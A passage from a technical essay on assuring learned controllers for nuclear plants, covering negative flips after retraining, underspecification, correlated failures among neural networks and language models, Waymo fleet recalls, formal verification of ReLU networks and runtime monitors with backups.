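The safety consultancy Adelard reached the same conclusion in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator. Adelard warns that modifying a learned component affects its behaviour on all inputs and is likely to introduce new errors. Predicting the effect is currently infeasible "for all but the simplest models", so developers have to repeat all the testing after a change, and usually the whole training process.

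### Negative flips

A retrained network can be better on average and still fail where the old one worked. Researchers call such a case a negative flip: an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. Suppose engineers run both versions on the same 10,000 test cases, and errors fall from 500 to 400:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
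| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 |

Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent because the update corrects 250 errors and introduces 150 new ones. The rise would be the same if the update had corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or corrected 500 and introduced 400.

If the test cases match real demands, an update that corrects 250 errors and introduces 150 new ones makes failure less likely, and an engineer who rejects every update with negative flips would miss this improvement. But if each of the 150 newly failing conditions occurs twice as often in the plant as each of the 250 corrected ones, the update makes failure more likely. The plant may also have procedures or backups for the known errors, but it has none for the new ones.

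Redundancy doesn't help if both trains receive the new version, because both then fail on the same 400 cases. If the plant updates only one train, they fail together only on the 250 cases that both versions get wrong. That is a good reason to update one train at a time, although technicians then have to maintain two versions.

### How often updates cause negative flips

The standard early measurements come from image classifiers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, changed one thing at a time and counted negative flips as a share of all test images:

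| Change | Error before | Error after | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second training run, same network and data | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Twice the training images, trained from scratch | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice the training images, starting from the old parameters | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% |
| Twice as many categories to tell apart | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

In the first row, nobody meant to change anything and the two versions have almost the same error rate, yet one image in 16 went from right to wrong. Starting from the old parameters reduced these flips only slightly and lost some of the improvement.

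Developers can train the new version to avoid flips. Yan and colleagues penalised it for departing from the old version's outputs, most heavily on images the old version had classified correctly. In the first row, this cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent but slightly raised the error rate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes later work that starts from a stricter rule, that the flip rate must be zero or below a fixed limit, but relaxes it into a similar penalty during training. Even if the rule held exactly, it would protect only the examples the developers had checked.

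More recent models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of openly available language models. They count flips as a share of the answers the old version got right, so their rates are higher than Yan's. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 3.1 points, but 31 of 1,196 correct answers became wrong. On a harder multiple-choice test, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but 365 of 1,245 correct answers became wrong. Many of those 365 had probably been lucky guesses, since the old version got only about 41 per cent of the questions right.

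On that multiple-choice test, most of the answers that flipped were ones the old model had been unsure of. But on one set of programming tasks, the old model's confidence predicted flips no better than chance, so engineers can't rely on retesting only the borderline cases. The models were fairly small, and the newest dates from April 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for larger or later ones.

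When a learned controller sets a valve, a change in its command from 41.0 to 41.2 per cent open is not a failure, so engineers have to define success for a whole run, for instance that the water level stays within limits for ten minutes after a disturbance. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) describes an update method based on such a definition. The method leaves the original network fixed, adds corrections for conditions in which the controller failed, and protects a stored set of conditions the controller already handled. If a correction is zero, the original command passes through unchanged. This makes retraining more like a ten-line code fix, because engineers can see when a correction is active. But the method protects only the stored conditions, which may not include the next emergency.

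### Equal scores, different behaviour

The second training run in Yan's table gave a different network because test scores leave much of a network's behaviour undecided. Suppose the feedwater network also reads reactor power. In normal operation, steam flow s and reactor power q rise and fall together, so on a common scale s = q throughout the training data. Reduce the network to a simple rule for the valve opening:

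u = a·s + b·q

Any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. One training run might end with a = 1 and b = 0, and another with a = 0 and b = 1. Both networks would perform equally well on any test drawn from the same data. But they would behave differently if a relief valve stuck open and steam flow rose by 20 per cent before reactor power followed. A network that learned to follow steam flow would open the feedwater valve 20 per cent further, while one that learned to follow reactor power would leave it where it was.

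This is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found it in every application they examined in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices, such as the starting parameters. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

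Similarly, the results of ten versions of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A replacement sensor at a nuclear plant could expose the same kind of difference between two versions of a controller.

Later tests with different seeds mostly agree. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained a 2019 language model five times on each of several tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the five versions were all about 85 per cent accurate, but any two disagreed on about 5 per cent of the answers.

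Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is closer to how developers often train controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed produced clearly different learning curves on simulated control tasks. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward but different seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on the same measure of behaviour. Three runs are a small sample, but a developer who had stopped after one could have reported an effect in the wrong direction.

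However, there is evidence that separately trained models can grow more alike. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models with different starting parameters became harder to tell apart as training went on. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more reliably on common words than on rare ones. If controllers behave similarly, which evidence from language models alone can't establish, two versions will differ most in rare conditions, such as emergencies.

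Fixing the seed is worth doing because it makes a training run easier to repeat. But it only ensures that the developer gets the same arbitrary choice again, and the same seed may lead to a different choice once the data change.

### The three factors applied to a learned controller

The NRC's three factors still give a sensible list of what to examine, but each supports a weaker claim when the component is learned.

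Of the design attributes, simplicity has to be judged separately for the program that runs a network and the function that the network computes. The program is often simpler than ordinary control software, because it does the same number of multiplications and additions in the same order every cycle. An emergency puts no extra load on it, so it avoids some of the triggers that worried Enzinna and colleagues. The function is harder to check, because a network that reads a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Testers of ordinary software handle this problem by dividing inputs into groups that the program treats alike and testing a few from each. But Adelard points out that a learned component's output often varies too irregularly for anyone to infer what happens between tested inputs.

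Attributes outside the network, such as a mechanical stop or a separate trip, keep their value after retraining as long as the new version places no new demands on them.

Process quality also has to cover the training. The training data act as the specification, as Adelard puts it, so leaving a kind of transient out of the data is like leaving the voltage dip out of the relay's requirements. The developer has to keep the choice of data, the simulator version, the reward or error measure, and the decision about when training stops under configuration control, because these are all design decisions.

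Adding good data can do harm too. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training examples are sudden transients, and the engineers add 25,000 examples of ordinary running. Transients fall from 1 per cent of the data to 0.8 per cent, so they count for a fifth less in the average error that training reduces. The retrained network may therefore handle transients worse, even if all the new data is accurate and the transient examples are unchanged.

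A reviewer can use careful records to repeat the training, but not to trace a requirement to the part of the network that meets it. Adelard doubts that there is yet settled good practice for developers to follow. Independent assessors, the other half of the British approach, can apply static analysis to the program that runs the network. They can often do little more with the trained network itself than feed it inputs and observe the outputs.

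Operating experience belongs to one version in one operational profile. Retraining changes the version, and the old record then supports the new one only as far as engineers can show that the new one is no worse. The profile can shift even if nobody touches the software. Suppose a learned controller fails on one in 10,000 ordinary demands and one in 100 demands at low power:

| Share of demands at low power | Probability of failure on demand |
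|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011 |
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00109 |

If the plant starts varying its output with the electricity market and a tenth of demands now arrive at low power, the controller fails ten times as often. Its excellent record was accurate, but only for the way the plant ran before.

Conventional software has the same weakness, as the Ariane 5 failure showed. It is worse for learned components because the two parts of the calculation are linked. A network tends to be least reliable where it had the least training data, which is usually in conditions that used to be rare. A shift in the profile makes more demands occur in those conditions. The controller can also cause the shift. If a new version holds the water level differently, the plant enters the next disturbance from a different state.

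Until recently, AI had almost no record in nuclear safety functions that could be transferred to a retrained controller. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues reported in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that any use of AI at nuclear plants then focused on applications unrelated to safety.

### Frozen, retrained or always learning

How much of this matters depends on when learning stops. A frozen network keeps the parameters it had when engineers approved it. It has a version number, technicians can check that both trains run the same file, and it builds up a service record as a relay does. Engineers still have to watch for changes in the operational profile, but they have only one version to judge.

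Periodic retraining means making that judgement again for each new version. If a plant retrains a standby controller every year and the controller is needed once a month, each version handles 12 real demands before it is replaced. Twelve demands without failure support only the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure on demand is below about 22 per cent, which is too weak a claim for a safety function. A simulator can supply thousands more demands, but only for the conditions its builders included.

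Retraining less often is a safety measure because each update may perform worse than the version it replaces. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) schedule updates in advance and limit the expected number that will perform worse. Clear improvements justify earlier and more frequent updates. When improvements are small compared with the random variation between versions, the developer should wait longer or accept more risk. Engineers normally decide when to retrain by habit. To use this method instead, a plant would need a history of earlier retrainings to estimate the risk of each update.

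A controller that learns during operation has no fixed version to approve. It may drift from the behaviour that engineers tested, and two trains that learn separately may come to respond differently to the same emergency. It could adapt to worn valves and fouled pipes, which a frozen network cannot do, but engineers would have to show that every change it could make to itself is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases, and in its report it mostly assumes that systems stop learning before they enter service.

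### When the conventional argument survives

Some learned controllers are much easier to justify than others. Control engineers are also used to changing many responses at once. A technician who adjusts one gain setting on an ordinary feedwater controller changes the valve's response to almost every input. Plants accept this because the controller has few settings, their effects are well understood, and engineers can calculate whether it will remain stable.

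A small frozen network can come close to that. If the network has no memory and reads water level and steam flow as 12-bit numbers, the earlier test rig could try all 16.8 million possible inputs in under five hours. Engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and map every input at which their valve commands differ by more than, say, 1 per cent. The map serves the same purpose as the list of functions affected by the ten-line fix. It may show that retraining for low power also changed the response at full power, and at which inputs. For somewhat larger networks, engineers may be able to prove limits on the output without running every case.

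The plant can narrow the problem further by using the network only within a tested range and switching to a conventional controller outside it. Within that range, a frozen network with two inputs is no harder to understand than a printed table of 16.8 million valve positions.

The map does not show which of two different commands is correct, so engineers still need a standard to judge them by. Each command also changes the water level that the network reads next, and a small difference between commands can build up into an oscillation. Engineers would therefore have to test the network together with the plant, or a good simulation of it, as they would after changing a gain.

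This argument weakens quickly as the network grows. If the designer lets it read the last five values of both signals, it has ten 12-bit inputs with about 10³⁶ possible combinations, too many for anyone to draw the map. The extra readings might well give smoother control, but a designer who expects to retrain the network and justify each new version may be better off leaving them out.

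## How often do learned components fail together?

If a network is too large for engineers to map, they may hope that a second component will catch its mistakes. The amount of protection depends on whether the second component is a copy of the same network, a different network trained on similar data, or a conventional controller.

### Identical copies of one model

A frozen network is a fixed calculation, so two copies with the same input give the same output. If the network fails on one demand in 1,000, so does the pair. A second copy helps if a processor burns out or a memory error corrupts one set of parameters, but it does not protect against a fault in the model. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), a proposal for voting among AI models, warns that identical copies could all fail in the same way and recommends using models with different designs, training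 data or starting parameters.

In a plant, each train has its own sensors, so the inputs differ slightly. Suppose the feedwater network gives a wrong command whenever the steam flow reading is between 40 and 42 per cent of its maximum, and the two flow sensors differ by 0.1 percentage points. When one reading falls in that band, the other does too about 95 per cent of the time.

Larger differences between the inputs help more. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, mounted five cameras at 30-centimetre intervals on the front of a car in a driving simulator. They gave 2,000 images from each camera to YOLOv8n, a neural network that draws boxes around the objects it recognises. With the centre camera alone, the network got 19.4 per cent of objects wrong, by missing them, mislabelling them or reporting objects that were not there. With a second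 camera, it got 15.5 per cent wrong in both views at once, and with all five, it got 9.7 per cent wrong in every view at once.

However, adding the second camera lowered the system's score on a standard 0-to-1 accuracy scale from 0.52 to 0.44 when the system accepted every object that appeared in either result. The side camera had a poorer view of the objects that counted in the test, and it added mistakes of its own. The 15.5 per cent error assumes a voting rule that always chooses the correct result when the two disagree, which no real rule can do.

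All five cameras were also the same kind of sensor. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) likewise concluded that engineers cannot assume neural networks fail independently, even if they use different data sources. It added that its results did not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

### Different models trained on similar data

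Shared training data can make learned components fail together, just as a shared specification can. Suppose two teams train different feedwater networks in the same plant simulator, and the simulator misrepresents how the water level swells when steam pressure drops. Both networks learn from the same error, and both pass their tests because the tests use that simulator. Recorded data can cause the same problem if they omit or mislabel a kind of transient.

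Networks can also fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. In the retraining experiment by Yan and colleagues, the two networks that differed only in their training run each got about 30 per cent of the test images wrong, and both were wrong on 23.9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 9.2 per cent.

Different designs can do better, as Nagao and Machida found when they gave the centre camera's images to several detectors:

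| Detectors | Objects that all of them got wrong |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD, an older design | 15.3% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, a later version | 14.5% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% |
| Five different designs | 4.4% |

The best partner for YOLOv8n cut the joint error by a factor of about 2.5, whereas four extra cameras cut it by a factor of two. But models with different designs do not reliably make different mistakes, so nobody could have chosen the best pair from the designs alone. SSD helped YOLOv8n less than another YOLO model did, yet SSD and FCOS together had the lowest joint error of all 21 pairs, 7.1 per cent.

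Pairs with more diverse designs could be combined without losing accuracy. With YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, the accuracy score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 when the system accepted objects from either detector, but stayed at 0.52 when it required both to agree. The share of objects that at least one detector got wrong also rose, from 19.4 per cent with one detector to 27.5 per cent with the pair. In a plant where either channel could act alone, some of those extra errors would start equipment by mistake.

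Nagao and Machida varied the design and the camera position but not the training data. Their results therefore don't show how much it would help to collect separate data for each network, which is the most direct remedy for a gap in the data.

### A measured joint-error rate in the difficulty model

In the difficulty model for two different methods, the probability of joint failure is the product of the two failure probabilities plus a covariance. Nagao and Machida's figures are sufficient for this calculation if we count an image as a failure whenever the detector makes any mistake in it.

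By that standard, YOLOv8n failed on 31.1 per cent of images. The counts imply that RT-DETR failed on 39.5 per cent, and both failed on 29.0 per cent:

0.290 = 0.311 × 0.395 + Cov, so Cov ≈ 0.167

If YOLOv8n and RT-DETR had failed independently, both would have failed on 12.3 per cent of images. The measured rate is 2.4 times as high, which is near the maximum possible because RT-DETR failed on 93 per cent of the images on which YOLOv8n failed. All five designs failed together on 22.9 per cent of images. Many images apparently contained at least one object that was very hard for any of the designs to detect.

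Counting objects instead of images makes the second detector look much more useful. The joint error is then 9.6 per cent; if the detectors failed independently, it would be at most about 3.4 per cent. Both counts are correct, so an engineer has to define failure before measuring diversity, since it would be easy to pick the more flattering definition afterwards.

The factor of 2.4 also understates the problem for reliable equipment. Two components that each fail on about a third of inputs can fail together at most about three times as often as they would if their failures were independent. But if two controllers each failed on one demand in 1,000 and shared 93 per cent of their failures, they would fail together 930 times as often as independent controllers would. The share of failures in common is therefore a better figure than the ratio to apply to other systems, although even that share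 may be quite different for rare failures.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

The largest studies of shared mistakes concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions and the other with answers from 71 models to 14,042. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average across pairs was 42 per cent on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 12.7 per cent, and 60 per cent on the second, where it would give 33 per cent.

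These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint-failure rates. They matter for a system that compares two channels and raises an alarm if the channels disagree. At the second leaderboard's average rate, the comparison would miss six in ten joint failures because both channels would give the same wrong answer. In a vote among three models, two that agree on a wrong answer outvote a correct third.

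On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture, after allowing for other differences. Buying from two companies does not guarantee diversity. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A plant that wants a diverse second supplier should ask both suppliers which existing models and data they started from.

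The researchers' regression for the second leaderboard also predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will choose the same answer when both are marked wrong about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, either because one wrong option is especially tempting or because the answer key is wrong and the better models agree on the right answer.

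Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. The older measure on which they built, called error consistency, is

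κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models with the same error rate e, this can be rearranged to give

P(both wrong) = e² + κ · e(1 − e)

When errors are rare, this is almost the same as the beta-factor formula, with κ in place of β. If two models each err on 10 per cent of questions and κ is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' own measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

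They applied it to 130 models and two sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. In the more accurate groups, the models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not make the mistakes much less similar.

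More accurate models can still make a safer pair, even when their errors are more correlated. If each model's error rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent while κ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the joint error rate falls from 3.7 to 1.2 per cent. This is about a threefold reduction, whereas an engineer who assumed independence would expect a 25-fold reduction.

Some systems average the outputs of several models instead of voting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. If errors of equal size have that correlation, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for uncorrelated errors. The correlation may overstate how alike the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But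 the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, who face the same difficulty.

These studies are good evidence against assuming that learned components fail independently, but none of their figures should go into a plant's risk model as β. The benchmark questions do not follow a plant's operational profile, and a wrong answer to one does not change the next, whereas a wrong valve command would change the demands that follow. The training data may also differ. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text. Two controllers could fail together less often than these models if their developers deliberately used different data, or more often if they had to share the plant's only simulator and set of records.

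### A learned component beside a conventional one

A conventional controller calculates its commands from rules and equations that an engineer chose, so a gap in the training data does not affect it. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends diversity in a system's architecture to reduce the trust that engineers must place in any single learned component, for example by putting sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels. It also advises weighing the benefit against the added complexity and the extra openings for attackers.

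The recommendation is sensible, but it does not provide a joint-failure rate. A network and a conventional controller can still fail together in several ways:

- Both read the same faulty level sensor.
- Engineers trained the network to imitate the conventional controller's past commands, including its mistakes.
- Engineers used the same inaccurate simulator to train the network and tune the conventional controller.
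- Both follow a specification that omits the same condition.

If engineers avoid these links, the two controllers may well tend to fail on different demands. The network might perform badly in a rare transient that was missing from its training data, while the conventional controller might perform badly when a worn valve no longer matches its equations. The covariance could then be close to zero or even negative. But this depends on the particular pair of controllers, so engineers should test it before relying on it.

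### Fleets that run one learned driver

Thousands of robotaxis can run copies of one driving system. Waymo, for example, runs the same software on much of its fleet, so those cars share any fault in a release. Whether many fail at once depends on what triggers the fault. The cars are not redundant channels, since one car cannot take over from another.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, which delayed some cars and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over. Waymo does not report how many cars had stopped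 in traffic.

By this account, the learned driver could usually handle a dark traffic signal, and the trouble came from a cautious rule about when to ask for help and too little capacity to answer. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100. If a power cut raises that to 1,000, the queue grows by 400 an hour, however well each car drives. The staff could cope with requests that came at unrelated times, but the power cut gave many cars the same reason to ask at once.

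A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo responded with software that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also relies more on the car's own decisions at intersections where it used to request a check.

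The school-bus fault was different because the cars encountered its trigger one at a time. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The system then wrongly determined that some cars that had stopped for a school bus were in the bus's way, and those cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

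The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo identified the first known incident on September 22. After media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, and in December it recorded the change as a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

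Developers commonly use learned models to predict what other road users will do, but the recall report does not specify whether the changed part was learned. The fault was in how the new predictions interacted with an older feature, much as the fault at Turkey Point was in how a self-test interacted with a safety function. The new predictions might even have been better on average than the old ones. Waymo corrected the fault by prioritizing staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

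Incidents continued after the correction. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin, Texas. One had a different cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

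In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, notes that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

The January case shows why a count of later incidents cannot establish whether the correction worked. The correction may have removed the software fault while a human error produced the same dangerous behaviour. The faulty release was also in wide use for only about two months, so there was more time for incidents after the correction than before it. However, several later incidents remain unexplained, and Waymo's software may have had a second fault or an incomplete fix. NHTSA says it will look for the causes.

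Other recalls also covered faults shared across the fleet. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. An NHTSA letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists 3,871 affected units. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

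One advantage of a shared release is that a company that finds a fault in one car can correct it in all of them within days. The events also show that two diverse networks may still depend on one set of rules or one remote team. If two feedwater networks rely on the same control-room operator to confirm unusual commands, a wrong answer from that operator can make both fail.

### When a claim of diversity deserves credit

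Engineers should give a second identical copy no credit against faults in the model. For two different networks, β = 1 is a sensible starting value, which engineers can lower if they have evidence about that particular pair. EPRI also uses β = 1 for controllers that two makers build from one specification.

The most direct evidence is a count of joint failures. Suppose the first feedwater network fails on one demand in 1,000, or about 300 times in 300,000 simulated demands. If the second network handles all 300 of those demands, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on less than 1 per cent of the demands that the first network fails on, and so that the pair fails together on fewer than one demand in 100,000.

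The ordinary formula for failure-free demands gives the same limit, because the pair has handled 300,000 demands without a joint failure. Diversity therefore makes the pair more likely to pass the demands, but does not reduce the number needed to support the claim. Engineers can save some effort by running the second network only on the demands the first one failed, but they must draw those demands from the operational profile. Failures found by searching for difficult conditions can reveal shared weaknesses but cannot give a joint failure rate.

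The test demands should also come from a source that neither network learned from, such as plant records or a separately built simulator, so that an error in the training data does not also hide the failures it causes. The count has to include the voting rule and any shared sensors or operators. Engineers must repeat the count after retraining either network, especially if they trained both on the same new data to correct a recent failure.

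Engineers can claim credit for a simple conventional trip with its own sensor without counting how often it and the network fail together, because Littlewood and Rushby's limit on the probability that both fail holds regardless of which demands each is likely to fail on. The engineers still have to justify the network's failure rate, the probability that the trip is imperfect, and the probability that a shared misunderstanding causes both to fail.

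## What evidence can support a learned controller before it is used?

Engineers need evidence to justify a network's failure rate before the plant depends on it, even with a simple trip beside the network. They can prove limits on its commands, add a monitor and a backup, and test the network in a simulator or alongside the existing controller.

### Proving limits on a network's commands

Testing shows what a network does with the inputs tested. Formal verification treats the network as a set of equations and covers every input in a chosen region. The method is easiest to follow for a network of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero.

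Take a toy version of the feedwater network with two such units. It reads steam flow s, as a fraction of the maximum, and sets the valve opening u in per cent:

h₁ = max(0, s), h₂ = max(0, s − 0.5), u = 100h₁ − 60h₂

The engineers want to prove that the valve never opens more than 80 per cent for any s between 0 and 1.

1. The solver first bounds each unit separately. The largest h₁ is 1 and the smallest h₂ is 0, so u cannot exceed 100. This limit is too loose, because those two values never occur together.
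2. The solver then splits the problem at the point where the second unit switches on. If s is at most 0.5, h₂ is zero and u = 100s, which is at most 50.
3. If s is at least 0.5, u = 100s − 60(s − 0.5) = 40s + 30, which is at most 70.
4. The two cases cover every input, so the valve never opens more than 70 per cent.

Had one case contained a violation, the solver would have returned the offending input as a counterexample.

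Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of them. The solver looks for an input that violates the property, and lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule as it searches. It then repairs these units one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repeated repairs. Often, splitting about a tenth of the units tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others.

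The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes and wanted to replace it with 45 small networks that would fit in three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice at inputs between those simulated.

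*Reluplex* reports proofs that none of the 42 networks checked ever advises "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For a different property, the solver succeeded on 41 networks and ran out of time on four. It also found an input at which one network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

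*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more varied set of networks. One of the smallest was a 275-parameter network for checking the stability of a drone controller, and the largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The set also included small vision transformers, a more recent type of image network. In the main part of the competition, the best tool settled 2,575 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

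Network size is a poor guide to what the tools can prove, and a network's presence in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved all its problems. For the largest classifier, the tools had to determine whether small changes to a particular image could alter the answer, and some problems changed only one pixel. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters, but their properties cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed. A plant needs proofs over such ranges because nobody knows in advance which readings an emergency will produce.

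The feedwater network has 64 units, which is small by these standards. If they are ReLU units, a solver may well be able to prove limits on the valve command, even in the version with too many possible inputs to test exhaustively.

Verification tools can be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect or unsupported answers from one tool, five from a second and two from a third. The first tool relies on sampling and is not claimed to give sound proofs. Some counterexamples also violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers differently. Engineers can reduce these risks by using two verifiers and proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 79 per cent when the safe limit is 80 per cent.

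### What a proof does not cover

A proof is only as useful as the property that engineers chose. One ACAS Xu property was that "clear of conflict" should never score as the worst advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the developers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. They noticed the problem with the property because the networks failed it. If a property is too weak and the network passes, engineers don't have the same reason to re-examine the property.

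The proof also does not cover sensor errors unless engineers include them. The feedwater network may give a suitable command for every possible water-level reading, but if the sensor sticks at 50 per cent, the network will give the command for 50 per cent whatever the real level is.

To establish that the water level stays safe, engineers need more than a limit on the valve opening. They have to prove something about the network and the plant together, since each command changes the next reading. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration, and the tools have to show that it keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. The car's starting speed varies by less than 1 per cent. Proofs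 over long periods and wide ranges of starting conditions are much harder, because the plant equations can be nonlinear and errors in the calculated limits can build up from one step to the next.

Such a proof applies to the equations that represent the car. If the real car's brakes are weaker than the equations assume, the proof does not cover the real car. For the feedwater valve, engineers would have to defend their equations for how the water level swells when steam pressure drops, and this might be harder than verifying the network.

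### Putting a monitor and a backup around the network

Runtime assurance requires less knowledge of the network. A simple monitor checks the plant and switches control to a conventional backup before the network can cause harm. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft. The 2017 version covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general.

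Suppose a network controls the inlet valve of a storage tank, and the water must never rise above 5 metres. With the valve fully open and nothing flowing out, the level rises by 5 centimetres a second. The valve takes 20 seconds to close from fully open, and the level sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres. The monitor checks once a second and needs another second to switch, so the network may stay in control for two seconds after the last check it passed.

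Let h be the measured level in metres and a the valve opening, from 0 to 1. In two seconds the network could open the valve by a further 0.1, to a′. The highest level the water could then reach is at most

peak = h + 0.05 + 0.1a′ + 0.5a′²

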